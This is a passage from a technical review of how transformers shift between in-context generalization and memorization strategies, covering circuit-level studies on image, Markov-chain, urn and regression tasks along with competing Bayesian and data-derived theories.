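Researchers confirmed that the second layer is reusable by taking networks from different stages of training and replacing their second layer with the one from the end of training. Apart from an initial flat period, the networks behaved almost as before, and those from the copying phase still copied. When the researchers froze the first layer at a given stage and swapped in later versions of the rest, the shift toward the hybrid stopped. The first layer therefore controls which strategy the network uses.

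Sharing the second layer also helps copying form. Singh and colleagues trained a network on prompts in which the labels changed randomly from one prompt to the next, so copying was the only useful strategy. The network got stuck on a plateau, although copying had formed quickly on the ordinary data, which also allowed the hybrid. When they gave the stuck network the finished second layer from an ordinary run and kept that layer fixed, the network soon learned to copy.

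That second layer came from a network that had once copied, so it might have preserved traces of the copying phase. To rule this out, they trained another network on data that only the hybrid could solve and transplanted its second layer at different stages. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million sequences allowed copying to form. Earlier layers had not developed enough, and later ones had probably become too specialized. Learning the hybrid can therefore produce a part that copying needs, even in a network that has never copied.

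The help depends on timing. When Singh and colleagues switched the hybrid-only network to ordinary data early in training, copying appeared for a while and then faded, but when they switched it late, copying never appeared. The hybrid does not need copying to develop first, since it formed at about the usual pace when they blocked the first-layer connections that copying requires. Copying still formed, slightly later, when they disabled the three first-layer heads that normally supported it from the start of training, so it does not depend on those particular heads.

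Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory, and reproduce it in a minimal model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \Big(\|p^{*}\!\otimes b^{*}\!\otimes c^{*} - p\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \mu\Big)\,\|s^{*}\!\otimes b^{*}\!\otimes c^{*} - s\otimes b\otimes c\|^2 + \kappa\,\|p\otimes s\|^2$$

The vectors p, s, b and c are what gradient descent has to learn, and the stars mark their targets. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying their entries in every combination, so a strategy works only when all its parts are right. Copying and the hybrid both need b and c, which represent the second layer. Copying also needs p, while the hybrid needs s, and the two strategies compete for the first layer because the κ term penalizes having both p and s.

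The two strategies' errors are multiplied together, so once one is small, reducing the other has less effect on the loss. The constant μ is the error that remains when copying is perfect. In the simulations, p has 20 entries and s has 160, so copying is faster to learn and forms first. But if μ is above zero, only the hybrid can bring the loss to zero, and copying eventually disappears.

The model also produced a brief setback in the hybrid while copying was forming. Singh and colleagues then found a similar dip in the real network's loss curves. This match is encouraging, but transience is not a test of the model, because they chose the learning speeds and the final preference to produce it.

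### Making copying last

With μ set to zero, the network permanently keeps whichever strategy it learns faster. Singh and colleagues looked for a change to the data that would have the same effect. In the ordinary task, copying requires recognizing that two different drawings show the same character, while the hybrid strategy compares the query with a fixed label. They made copying easier by using exactly the same image in the context and the query. Each class still had 20 images, so this did not change what the hybrid strategy required.

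Copying then persisted to the end of training. It also persisted, with no sign of decline, in 12-layer transformers with MLPs trained on prompts with eight labeled images, three of which matched the query. The evidence from these larger networks is weaker, because copying only partly faded in the comparison run with ordinary images.

The formula from Wurgaft and colleagues implies a prediction for this experiment, though they did not make one. Matching images let both strategies predict the label almost perfectly, so the loss difference ΔL approaches zero and G should persist. The constant μ plays much the same role in the minimal model as ΔL does in the Bayesian one, so the intervention supports both accounts equally.

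The Bayesian and circuit accounts disagree when memorizing is faster to learn than copying. Nguyen and Reddy's queries were exact copies, so a perfect copier would have no more loss than a perfect memorizer. With ΔL at zero, the Bayesian formula leaves only the complexity penalty, which favors G whenever M's table makes M more complex. But their networks memorized when trained on far fewer than 10,000 items, and most never learned to copy. The circuit account explains this result, because the MLP had removed the loss before the attention head could form.

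Wurgaft and colleagues avoided this case by adding noise to the items in their classification task. They could perhaps account for it with a complexity measure that reflects how easily a particular network stores labels. Changing β would not be enough, because raising two sizes to the same positive power never reverses their order.

### Independent or shared circuits

In Nguyen and Reddy's model, memorization and copying run in parallel and interact only through the loss, so the chance to memorize can only delay or prevent copying. Singh and colleagues, however, found that the chance to learn the hybrid helped copying form. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in architecture. An MLP that receives the query can store labels without using the attention head, whereas a network without MLPs has to store them in its attention layers, which also do the copying.

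Singh and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers with MLPs. With 12,800 classes and 20 images per class, copying rose and fell much as before. With the same number of classes but only five images per class, copying faded and then came back. This is an exception to the usual one-way change from G to M, and the Bayesian formula does not allow for it. With few classes and few images, pure memory became much stronger, as one would expect if MLPs provide a separate store. Singh and colleagues concluded that the final strategy of small networks with MLPs is hard to determine, and they limited their main analysis to networks without MLPs.

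Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, found both kinds of interaction in a single theory. They studied attention-only transformers that complete pairs of tokens. Some tokens have a usual partner, and others are so rare that the network never sees them twice. They proved that, under certain symmetry assumptions about the data and the weights, gradient descent stays within a small set of interpretable directions. In a two-layer network, almost all the learning took place along four of these directions, three that make up the induction circuit and one that stores the usual partners.

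In the experiments, the network memorized the usual partners first, which reduced the gradient for copying. If 10 percent of the queries are rare tokens and 10 percent of the others have an unusual partner, memory can handle the remaining 81 percent. After memorization, the induction circuit therefore receives only about 19 percent of the gradient it would otherwise get. Repeating the relevant pair in the context increases the gradient for copying, and in long contexts this gradient grows in proportion to the number of repetitions.

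Accounts in which a network learns the shorter program first have difficulty explaining this order. A table of token pairs takes more space to write down than a copying rule, but in this network it needs only one learned direction, while copying needs three to develop together. The theory simplifies memorization by treating all the pairs as interchangeable, so it does not show how memorization time depends on D.

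Musat and colleagues also trained three-layer networks, in which an induction circuit can use any two layers. Two of the three possible circuits share the first-layer head and help each other, while the third uses the second and third layers and competes with both. The winning circuit depended on the initial weights. For example, a large starting value in one circuit could help another by weakening their common rival. The circuits that cooperate are both ways of copying, so this result supports the general idea of shared parts but not the specific claim that memory helps copying to form.

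### Transience without induction heads

Wurgaft and colleagues object that mechanisms like these are too specific, because transience also occurs in their one-layer urn networks, which have no induction heads.

This is a good argument against treating Singh and colleagues' mechanism as a general explanation of transience, but a weaker one against the idea of a race. Nguyen and Reddy's main transformer also has only one layer, and it does not need the two-step mechanism because each item and its label arrive in a single token. Their growth equations describe an attention head that finds a match, but other kinds of circuits can also grow at different rates.

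Still, no equation in their paper applies directly to urns. They assume that memory uses only the query, whereas M for urns has to use the context to identify the urn. Both M and G rely on the same color counts, so a network could use one counting step for both, much as the two strategies share the second layer in Singh and colleagues' networks. A circuit theory of the urn task would have to identify the parts and derive how fast each grows, as Gibson, Cui and Reddy attempt for Markov chains.

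Wurgaft and colleagues leave the question of how gradient descent produces their tradeoff to future work. They regard their approach and Nguyen and Reddy's as complementary. Reddy is an author of both papers. The circuits' growth rates could be the mechanism behind the Bayesian formula in the settings where it fits. But the networks that memorized Nguyen and Reddy's exact copies show that a faster-learning circuit can dominate even when the slower one is simpler and would fit just as well.

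## Four strategies and their circuits in transformers trained on Markov chains

The order of the balls does not matter in the urn task, so M and G both use only the color counts. When order matters, networks can also differ in whether they use it. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* introduced a task of this kind, based on Markov chains, and later work on the task builds on that paper. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* identifies the circuits behind the resulting strategies and tests what determines which strategy a network uses.

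A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next symbol's probabilities depend only on the current symbol. For m symbols, an m × m table of transition probabilities describes the whole chain, with one row for each current symbol. Over a long sequence, each symbol's share settles at a fixed value, and these shares form the stationary distribution. Both groups used 10 symbols and drew every row from a uniform Dirichlet distribution. Each table is one task, so D is the number of tables in the training set.

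### Counting symbols or pairs

A predictor can summarize a prompt by how often each symbol occurs, or by how often each symbol follows each other symbol. Either summary can serve to recognize a training chain or to estimate a new one, which makes four predictors. The two generalizing ones are

$$G_1(j) = \frac{n_j + 1}{C + m}, \qquad G_2(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + m}$$

Here $i$ is the current symbol, $n_j$ is the number of times $j$ occurs in the prompt, $n_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ follows $i$, and $n_i$ is the sum of $n_{ij}$ over all $j$. $G_1$ is the add-one rule from the urn task. $G_2$ applies the same rule to the symbols that have followed $i$.

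The memorizing predictors $M_1$ and $M_2$ both average the stored tables:

$$M(j \mid i) = \frac{\sum_d \ell_d\, T^{(d)}_{ij}}{\sum_d \ell_d}$$

$T^{(d)}_{ij}$ is the probability that chain d moves from i to j, and $\ell_d$ measures how well chain d fits the prompt. $M_1$ computes this fit from the stationary distribution, as though the symbols were independent draws. $M_2$ multiplies the probabilities of the transitions that occurred. After weighting the chains, both use the current symbol to look up the matching row of each transition matrix.

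Suppose there are two training chains over the symbols A and B. One repeats the current symbol with probability 0.9, and the other switches with probability 0.9. The prompt is A B A B A B A.

| Predictor | Probability that B comes next | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $G_1$ | 0.44 | B makes up three of the seven symbols |
| $G_2$ | 0.80 | B followed A all three times |
| $M_1$ | 0.50 | Both chains produce A and B equally often, so the counts cannot separate them |
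| $M_2$ | 0.90 | Six switches in a row almost certainly come from the switching chain |

$M_2$ is the best predictor for the training chains and $G_2$ the best for new ones, so they correspond to M and G in the other tasks. For sequences of 256 symbols, Gibson, Cui and Reddy calculate that $M_2$ has the lowest loss on the training chains, followed by $G_2$ and then $G_1$, across the range of D they examined. The rank of $M_1$ depends on D. When there are only a few chains, they are easy to tell apart by their symbol counts, but as D grows, some chains will have similar counts, and the loss of $M_1$ eventually rises above that of $G_2$.

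### Four phases

Park and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 4 to 2,048 chains. They tested whether a network used pairs of adjacent symbols by shuffling the prompt, which preserves the symbol counts but destroys the order. They tested whether it had memorized the training chains by giving it sequences from a new chain and checking whether its predictions were closer to the training tables than to an equally large set of random tables. When plotted by training time and number of training chains (D), the results of the two tests formed four regions, or phases. In each phase, the network's outputs were closest to those of one predictor.

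They fitted each network as a mixture of the four predictors. The mixture weights, estimated from the training chains alone, also predicted how the error on new chains would rise and fall during training. With 64 chains, for instance, the error on new chains fell as the network moved from $G_1$ to $G_2$, then rose as the network began to drift toward $M_2$ after about 1,000 steps.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy reproduced the phases with 8 to 1,024 chains and up to a million training steps. Nearly all their networks first resembled $G_1$. With few chains, they moved to $M_1$ and then gradually to $M_2$, without passing through $G_2$. With many chains, they stayed near $G_1$ for a while and then switched abruptly to $G_2$. With an intermediate number, they reached $G_2$ but later drifted to $M_2$, the same transience seen in the other tasks.

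The attention patterns changed at the same borders. In the $G_1$ and $M_1$ phases, the first layer spread its attention over the whole sequence. In the pair-based phases, $G_2$ and $M_2$, it concentrated on the previous symbol. The second layer's attention was selective in $G_2$ and diffuse in $M_2$. One-layer networks never reached either pair-based phase.

### Tracing the circuits

To find the circuits, Gibson, Cui and Reddy treated the transformer as a graph of 23 connections between its parts. They ran the network on 512 sequences and replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average over those sequences. If the output hardly changed, it did not depend on sequence-specific information from that connection. They kept the connections with large effects, cut all the others at once, and checked whether the remaining circuit still behaved like the full network. Based on this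 check, they added or removed a few connections in three of the four circuits.

The circuit for $G_2$ is a two-layer induction head, as in the image task, but it takes an average instead of copying one item. If the current symbol is A, the second layer attends to every position whose previous symbol was A and averages the symbols there. This average gives the frequency of each symbol after A, which the last MLP turns into a prediction. In the traced circuit, most signals between the two attention layers also pass through the first MLP, although an induction head does not require this.

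$M_2$ uses a different design, which the paper calls an encoder-pool-decoder circuit. The first attention layer again supplies the previous symbol, and the first MLP encodes each pair of neighboring symbols as a vector λ. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the sequence, and the second MLP combines the average with the current symbol to make a prediction:

$$\varphi = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i), \qquad \text{prediction} = \psi(s_C, \varphi)$$

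The average φ is called a task vector because it indicates which chain produced the prompt. The function ψ represents the second MLP, which stores the transition tables. The encoding λ has to be nonlinear because if it just added a code for the previous symbol to a code for the current one, the average would contain only the symbol counts and not which symbol followed which.

A transplant experiment supports this reading. When the researchers took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network was processing a sequence from another, the network predicted from the first chain's table. The task vectors also distinguished the training chains better as training went on. Tests with simple linear decoders suggest that the vectors mostly encode the chain's identity rather than the pair frequencies, at least when D is small for the network's size.

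The evidence is weaker at intermediate D. The team traced the memorizing circuits in a network trained on 32 chains. In networks trained on 64 and 128 chains, the $M_2$ circuit alone performed poorly, and they had to restore many more connections to recover the behavior. The transplant still worked, so the task vector seems to be real, but the sparse diagram is incomplete. They associate the extra connections with networks trained on enough chains to form an induction head, although 64 is below their estimate of that number.

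The encoder-pool-decoder circuit can also generalize. A simplified version approximates $G_2$ without an induction head if it is trained on enough chains and its task vector has about 100 numbers or more (one for each pair of symbols). Matching a network's outputs to a predictor therefore does not show which circuit produced them.

### The kinetic threshold

Whether a network reaches $G_2$ depends sharply on D. Gibson, Cui and Reddy measured how much of the second layer's attention fell on symbols that immediately followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. They counted the induction head as formed if this share passed 0.45 during training. The border between networks that formed the head and those that did not was at about 94 chains. They then trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains, with different starting weights. Some formed the induction head early and the others had not formed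 it after 50,000 steps, with few networks in between.

They call the border a kinetic threshold because they attribute it to how quickly memorization and the induction head develop. Memorizing takes longer when there are more chains to store, whereas the time the induction head takes to form, if it forms at all, barely depends on $D$. Below the threshold, $M_1$ develops first and holds back the induction head, much as memorization held back copying in Nguyen and Reddy's experiments.

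To explain why the outcome is so often all or nothing, they picture the output as a mixture of two circuits' predictions, a and b:

$$\text{prediction} = \theta\,\pi_a + (1-\theta)\,\pi_b$$

Gradient descent raises θ when circuit a gives the correct symbol a higher probability than circuit b does. Each circuit's gradient is also proportional to its share of the mixture. A circuit with a small early lead therefore gets a larger share and learns faster, while the other slows down. If θ adjusts quickly enough, the early leader can come to dominate the mixture even if the other circuit would have reached a lower loss.

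A threshold would also appear without a race if the network always ended up with whichever of $M_1$ and $G_2$ had the lower loss, since $M_1$ has the lower loss when chains are few and the higher loss when they are many. The researchers therefore changed the speed of learning directly. In one experiment, they slowed the formation of the induction head by reducing the gradient on the first layer's attention to the previous symbol to a tenth. They also trained for ten times as many steps so that the slower networks had time to finish. The threshold roughly doubled. In another experiment, they sped up memorization by giving the second MLP the identity of the chain that generated each sequence, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

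The first experiment is more informative because reducing a gradient changes neither the function the network computes at given weights nor the loss of any strategy. The threshold still moved, so the speed of learning must matter. Giving the network the identity of the chain lowers the loss of memorization as well as giving it a head start, so an account based on loss also predicts a higher threshold.

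### Why the induction head forms abruptly

The induction head needs its first layer to attend to the previous symbol and its second layer to match the current symbol against the information that the first layer has stored. Each change seems useless without the other. To see how gradient descent finds this combination, Gibson, Cui and Reddy built a simplified network without MLPs and trained it on new chains in every batch, which is the limit of very large D. Two numbers, the strength a of attention to the previous symbol and the strength b of the matching, describe most of what the network learns.

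The simplified network first learns $G_1$, with a and b both near zero. A careful calculation shows that each number then has a small push of its own. A rougher calculation, which replaces the counts in a sequence with their expected values, leaves out these pushes. It suggests that the loss depends only on the product of a and b, so neither could start growing without the other, and nothing would favor both becoming positive over both becoming negative.

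The push on a comes from a slight tendency of random chains to return to the symbol they just left. With 10 symbols, the average probability of returning to the same symbol after two steps is about 0.108 instead of 0.100, so attending to the previous symbol helps a little even without any matching. The push on b comes from symbols that often follow the current one. If the current symbol is A and B often follows A, the running average of the sequence contains slightly more A than usual at earlier occurrences of B, because A often came just before. Matching on that average therefore slightly favors B, even before the first layer has learned to look back one step.

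Near the $G_1$ plateau, the two numbers grow at approximately constant rates:

$$\frac{da}{dt} \approx \frac{F}{3C}, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_C}{3C}$$

F is about 0.08 for 10 symbols, and I is a positive constant that depends on how the chains were drawn. $H_C$ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/C, which grows like log C. It appears because an extra A changes a running average over i symbols by about 1/i, and these changes add up over the sequence.

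The loss barely changes while a and b grow slowly and steadily. But attention weights depend exponentially on a and b, so once both reach about 1, attention quickly concentrates on the matching positions, and the model's behavior changes suddenly as the loss drops.

In one test, the team randomly replaced the second-to-last symbol of every sequence. This removes the tendency to return, which had made a grow independently of b. The theory predicts that b should still grow in proportion to time, while a should now grow with the square of time because its growth depends on b. In the simplified network, both grew as predicted.

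The theory also predicts that formation time grows with context length C, like C/log C if the network predicts only the symbol after a full-length prompt, and like C/(log C)² if it predicts every symbol in the sequence, as is usual. Doubling the context from 256 to 512 symbols would make formation take about 1.8 times as long in the first case and 1.6 times in the second. A less restricted two-layer network, with a final MLP, agreed with both predictions when trained with plain gradient descent and a simple learned positional bias.

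The agreement does not hold under more common settings. With AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each gradient by its recent size, the formation time was roughly constant when the network predicted every symbol. With rotary position encoding, which represents positions by rotating the vectors that attention compares, the predicted scaling failed. The main transformer, which had the threshold of 94 chains, used both. The theory explains well how an induction head can form suddenly from weak statistical cues, but does not give the formation time in the network where the race was measured.

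### What a four-strategy Bayesian formula would predict

Wurgaft and colleagues would extend their formula to these four predictors by also modeling the choice between single symbols and pairs, but neither they nor Gibson, Cui and Reddy fitted such a version. The formula itself is easy to write down. With $L_Q$ for the average loss of predictor Q on the training chains and $K_Q$ for its compressed size, the weight of each predictor would be

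$$p(Q \mid \text{data}) \propto \exp\!\big(-\gamma N^{1-\alpha} L_Q - \ln 2\; K_Q^{\beta}\big)$$

As with two predictors, the simplest one leads at first, and a more complex one can overtake it only by having a lower loss. This gives the right order when there are many chains. $G_1$ is simple, $G_2$ needs slightly more code and fits better, and $M_2$ needs a large table and fits best. Once a network has reached $G_2$, its later drift to $M_2$ is a choice between two strategies like those in the urn and regression tasks, and the original formula may describe it equally well. (Gibson, Cui and Reddy expect this drift to stop above a second, much higher threshold, which they attribute to limited capacity.)

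With few chains, the formula predicts the wrong order. A table for 32 chains contains 3,200 numbers, or 102,400 bits at 32 bits each, whereas counting pairs instead of single symbols adds only a line or two to a program. The formula should therefore predict $G_2$ before either memorizing predictor, unless the penalty for the table is almost as small as the penalty for those extra lines. The networks instead went from $G_1$ to $M_1$ and skipped $G_2$. The stage at $M_1$ is also hard to explain, because $M_1$ needs the same table as $M_2$, has a higher loss, and has no obviously shorter program.

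Measuring complexity by what a transformer must learn to build would remove much of this difficulty. $M_1$ can use the nearly uniform attention that a network starts with, while both pair-based strategies require the network to learn to attend to the previous symbol. An experiment by Park and colleagues fits this idea. When they changed the input so that each token represented the latest transition as well as the current symbol, the $M_1$ phase disappeared, since the network could now count pairs as easily as single symbols. Wurgaft and colleagues themselves suggest replacing compressed code with a measure that depends on the architecture.

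The order also changed with architectural details that affect neither the losses nor the programs of the four predictors. When Park and colleagues replaced rotary position encoding with learned position vectors, a network trained on 128 chains resembled $M_1$ for a long time before either pair-based strategy appeared. Making the networks four times wider raised the number of chains needed for $G_2$ from 64 to 1,024. The mixing weights behind the first result may be imprecise, because $M_1$ and $G_1$ make similar predictions when there are many chains. But if the weights are roughly right, no choice of α, β and γ can reproduce that order when complexity is measured by compressed program length, because $M_1$ needs a table of 12,800 numbers and $G_2$ needs none.

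Even a complexity measure designed for transformers would not explain the effect of reducing the gradient. This change doubled the threshold but didn't alter the architecture or the loss at any setting of the weights, so any measure based on those, including the local learning coefficient, would stay the same. The formula could include a separate learning rate for each strategy, but those rates would have to come from a theory of how the circuits form. The split among the networks trained on the same 94 chains is also a problem for the formula, as it was in Nguyen and Reddy's runs, because only the starting weights differed.

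## Theories that derive the order of strategies from the data and the learning rule

The explanations so far all rely on measurements of trained networks, such as α, β and γ, local learning coefficients, or the speed at which an MLP memorizes. Cagnetta and Christensen try to do without them. For urns, they use the number of urns D, the number of colors m, and the number of draws C in each training sequence to calculate how much training data each strategy needs. In their formulas, N is the number of sequences, which they call documents. Turnbull and Simon derive the order of the strategies in regression, for a learner that cannot form new internal features or circuits.

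### How many documents it takes to learn the urns

A learner that wants to use M has to find out the proportions of every urn. The m proportions of an urn sum to one, so the whole table has D(m − 1) unknown numbers. Suppose for a moment that every document came with a label naming its urn. After N documents, each urn would have supplied about NC/D balls, and the best way to estimate its proportions would be the add-one rule applied to all of those balls. That rule's excess loss after n balls was about (m − 1)/(2n), so setting n to NC/D gives

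$$\text{excess loss per ball} \approx \frac{D(m-1)}{2NC}$$

This is the amount by which the learner's loss exceeds M's, which is computed with the exact urns. Real documents have no labels, but a long document almost always contains enough information to identify its urn, so the missing labels add little to the learner's loss after it has trained on many documents.

Cagnetta and Christensen also derive the law without assuming labels. They consider an ideal Bayesian learner that knows D, m and the source distribution, and uses the documents to narrow down the possible tables of urns. No method that sees the same documents can have a lower loss, averaged over random draws of the urns. This learner's excess loss on a new document equals the information the document adds about the table. By a standard result in statistics, the information that N documents give about d unknown numbers grows like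 ½ d log N, because the error in each number shrinks like 1/√N. One more document therefore adds about d/(2N). Substituting D(m − 1) for d and dividing by the C balls in the document gives the same formula.

The proof keeps D, m and C fixed while N grows without limit. The documents must also be long enough to distinguish one table of urns from another. Three balls per document are enough if there are no more urns than colors, and five are enough for up to m(m + 1)/2 urns.

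In Cagnetta and Christensen's experiment with 32 colors, 512 urns and 128 draws per document, the table has about 512 × 32 = 16,384 parameters, and 128 documents contain the same number of balls. Training therefore reaches one ball per parameter at N = 128. They use this point, N = Dm/C, as the scale on which M emerges.

The figure of 128 documents gives a scale for the switch, not the moment it happens. At that point, at least 384 of the 512 urns have not contributed a document, so no learner could know their proportions. The formula also breaks down there, because it gives an excess loss of 0.48 nats per ball, while the ideal learner's excess never exceeds about 0.13 nats in this example, even before it has seen any documents. The formula's value falls to 0.13 only at about 490 documents, and to 0.048 at 1,280.

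The ideal learner predicts so well without training because it is given the source distribution. Its best prediction before the first document is the add-one rule, so it starts as G and gradually becomes M. A transformer starts from random weights, so it also has to learn the add-one rule, which requires a second calculation.

### When the add-one rule comes first

The add-one rule is a linear function of the color counts, apart from its final rescaling. A general linear map from m counts to m predictions has about m² parameters, or 1,024 for 32 colors. By a similar argument to the earlier one, a learner that estimates such a map from N documents has a loss about m²/(2NC) higher than G's.

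Learning the map is worthwhile once this excess is smaller than g, the amount by which G improves on giving every color the same probability. That happens when

$$N \gtrsim \frac{m^2}{2Cg}$$

For 32 colors and 128 draws, g is about 0.23 nats per ball, computed from the exact loss of the add-one rule, so G becomes worth learning after about 17 documents. This condition does not depend on the number of urns, because documents from any urn help the learner estimate the same map. M's table, however, gains 31 unknown proportions with each new urn.

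With 512 urns, the scale for G is about 17 documents and the scale for M is 128, so G should come first. With 16 urns, the scale for M falls to 4 documents, and G has no period in which to appear. The two scales are equal when

$$D = \frac{m}{2g}$$

which is about 69 urns in this example. Far above that number, the network should generalize first, and the range of N over which it does so grows in proportion to D.

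Another reason M differs from the add-one rule when there are few urns is that its output is always a mixture of the D stored urns. With fewer urns than colors (D < m), such a mixture cannot raise or lower each color's probability independently, the way the add-one rule does. A network that follows M closely can therefore pass through G only if D is at least m.

If the number of documents is fixed instead, the threshold between M and G is about NC/m urns, or 512 urns for 128 documents and 5,120 for 1,280. As in the Bayesian account, the threshold rises with the amount of training. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that transience is inevitable as the corpus grows, unless something limits the network's parameters or its training.

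### Tests on transformers

They tested these scales on one-layer transformers with a single attention head and between 50,000 and 3 million weights. Each network trained on a fixed collection of N documents, usually over several passes. Each point on the learning curves averages four runs, each with its own urns, documents and starting weights.

For 12 combinations of m and D, they plotted the loss on familiar urns, scaled so that uniform guessing is 1 and M is 0, against N. The curves were far apart, but they fell on top of one another when plotted against the number of balls per parameter, NC/(Dm), and their final decline followed the predicted 1/N. With 128 colors and 16 urns, the curves for documents of 128, 256 and 512 draws also coincided on the new axis, as predicted.

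The loss on new urns tests the other half of the theory. It first fell at a rate that did not depend on D, and the curves for different numbers of colors and draws coincided after rescaling by m²/g. The loss then rose steeply at about one ball per parameter, as the networks specialized in the training urns.

The linear dependence on D also rules out one way the networks might find the urns. A classical method reconstructs the urns from how often each pair of colors occurs in the same document. The contributions to these frequencies that distinguish the urns are about 1/(Dm), while the random error is about 1/√(mN), so the error is small enough only when N is at least of order D²m. Doubling the number of urns would therefore quadruple the documents needed, but the transformers needed only about twice as many.

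Cagnetta and Christensen describe the agreement as having no fitted parameters. This is true of the axes, which use only m, D and C, but the theory does not give the whole shape of the curve between the two scales. They chose the network width, batch size, learning rate and training length separately for each combination of m, D, C and N, and stopped each run where the loss on fresh documents from the training urns was lowest. This is a sensible way to find out what the data allow, but each curve therefore combines the best results from many networks instead of following one network through training. The theory does not include training steps, and a network can take far longer to reach M than the amount of data requires.

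The calculation for G assumes that the network learns a linear map, which has m² adjustable numbers. The add-one rule needs almost none, since it treats every color alike. Cagnetta and Christensen appeal to a simplicity bias to explain why a network would learn a linear map first, and they state that they have not proved that their estimate applies to a trained transformer. The main reason to think m² is the right count is the agreement across different values of m.

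### What derivation adds to the Bayesian account

Cagnetta and Christensen object that the Bayesian framework assumes its power law and its preference for short programs instead of deriving them. In the new theory, the number of unknown proportions replaces the compressed program as the measure of complexity. Each proportion adds to the loss because the learner has to estimate it from data. Learning the urns adds about ½ D(m − 1) log N nats to the total loss over all the training documents. This is the same free-energy penalty as before, applied to the whole table of urns, so for an ideal learner one can calculate λ instead of estimating it with a sampler.

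The new theory also covers the start of learning, which the Bayesian formula leaves out. Before training a network, Cagnetta and Christensen can estimate how much data it needs to get from uniform guessing to G.

But the Bayesian formula has a wider scope. It predicts a network's loss and also its outputs when they fall partway between G and M. It takes the number of training steps into account, applies to both regression and classification, and can describe the effect of network width if refitted. Cagnetta and Christensen remove the effect of width by choosing the best width for each amount of data. They leave the training dynamics of their transformers to future work and identify these dynamics as the link to Wurgaft and colleagues' formula.

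### Generalization as an unfinished form of memorization

In regression, Turnbull and Simon explain the order without comparing two separate strategies. They argue that G is roughly what a learner has when it has learned only the simplest parts of M. Their learner is kernel regression, whose prediction for a new prompt z is

$$\hat f(z) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, k(z, z_i)$$

Here a prompt is one list of numbers containing all its examples and the query. The kernel $k$ is the fixed measure of similarity, and $N$ is the number of training prompts. Training sets only the weights $a_i$, so the learner cannot learn new features as a transformer can.

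A kernel determines the order in which such a learner picks up the parts of a function. Any function can be written as a sum of components called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue that measures how strongly the kernel favors it. After training, the learner has acquired approximately the fraction

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \zeta}$$

of component i. In this formula $\lambda_i$ is the component's eigenvalue (unrelated to the local learning coefficient), and ζ is a number that falls as the training set grows. When ζ is 0.1, the learner has acquired 91 percent of a component with eigenvalue 1 but only 9 percent of one with eigenvalue 0.01. When ζ has fallen to 0.001, it has acquired 91 percent of the second component too.

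For the kernels that Turnbull and Simon study, the eigenfunctions are approximately polynomials in the numbers of the prompt, and those of lower degree have larger eigenvalues. They worked out which polynomials make up M. The first has degree 1 and applies the average of the training vectors to the query. The next important one has degree 3:

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{C} y_i x_i\Big)^{\!\top} x_{\text{query}}$$

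Each $y_i$ equals **w** · $x_i$ plus noise, so over a long prompt the sum in brackets points in nearly the same direction as **w**. The term therefore estimates the task from the prompt, whether the task is new or familiar. As the prompt gets longer, ridge regression approaches the same expression up to a constant factor.

The later terms, of degree 5, 7 and so on, multiply several such sums together. Their sizes depend on finer details of the training vectors, such as skewness (how lopsided the set is) and kurtosis (how heavy its tails are). They pull the estimate away from the true vector and toward the nearest training vector. G does not need these terms because a normal distribution has no skewness or excess kurtosis, but a finite set of vectors drawn from one always has a little of both, which M uses.

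Unlike the Bayesian formula, this explains why a network that has not reached M should be close to G rather than to some other predictor. A learner that knows only the average and spread of the training vectors treats them as if they came from a normal distribution, and in this experiment they did. This source is convenient because if the entries of the vectors were all 1 or −1, the true G would also depend on details beyond the average and spread, and the theory would predict that a network first learns something like ridge regression instead of G. Urns with a uniform Dirichlet source are convenient in the same way, because the best predictor for new urns is linear in the counts.

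The resemblance to G is rough when prompts are short. The degree-3 term recovers on average only C/(C + m + 1) of the true vector, which is 64 percent for 16 examples in 8 dimensions. Adding a degree-5 term can raise this to about 85 percent, but the kernel does not always learn that term before the ones that memorize.

### How much of the order needs learned features

Kernel regression becomes computationally impractical long before it memorizes, so Turnbull and Simon also trained networks with 8,192 random features. In these networks, the first layer keeps its random starting values, and training changes only the output weights. With 8 tasks in 4 dimensions and 5 examples per prompt, the error on new tasks fell below M's as the network learned the degree-3 term, between about 100,000 and a million training prompts. After about 10 million prompts, the degree-5 term began to grow and the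 error rose back toward M's. The generalizing stage therefore appeared and declined without any learned features.

Turnbull and Simon made the problem easier for the network by choosing a kernel in which the prediction is always linear in the query and by leaving out the polynomials of even degree in the prompt, which contribute nothing to M. They expect more general kernels to behave the same way given enough data.

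Another run used only 4 tasks in 3 dimensions, with the task vectors placed so that their average was zero and their spread was equal in every direction. With 96 examples per prompt, the network came close to perfect generalization and showed no sign of memorizing after more than 800 million training prompts. Although this was a single run, it shows that a small number of tasks does not by itself prevent generalization. Adding random tasks usually helps because it makes the set more like a normal distribution. The accidental skewness and kurtosis shrink roughly like 1/√D, where D is the number of tasks, so quadrupling the number of tasks roughly halves them.

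Turnbull and Simon then tested this idea on 12-layer transformers, which do learn features. Each network trained on a set of 256 regression vectors in 8 dimensions, with an average of zero and equal spread in all directions. One set was otherwise random. The other two each consisted of 128 vectors and their negatives, which removes all skewness. A computer search then reduced the excess kurtosis to 30 percent of its original value in one of these sets and to almost none in the other. All the networks first approached G. The network trained on the random set began to memorize first, followed by the one trained on the 30 percent set. The network trained on the set with almost no excess kurtosis was still generalizing when training ended at 300,000 steps. Because the random set also had some skewness, comparing the other two networks better isolates the effect of kurtosis.

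This result is hard to explain with the rational account. The number of tasks was the same in every run, and small differences in M's performance do not explain the delay. A program could store the symmetric sets in half the space by keeping 128 vectors and a rule for reversing their signs. A penalty on program length should then make networks memorize those sets sooner, but they did so later or not at all.

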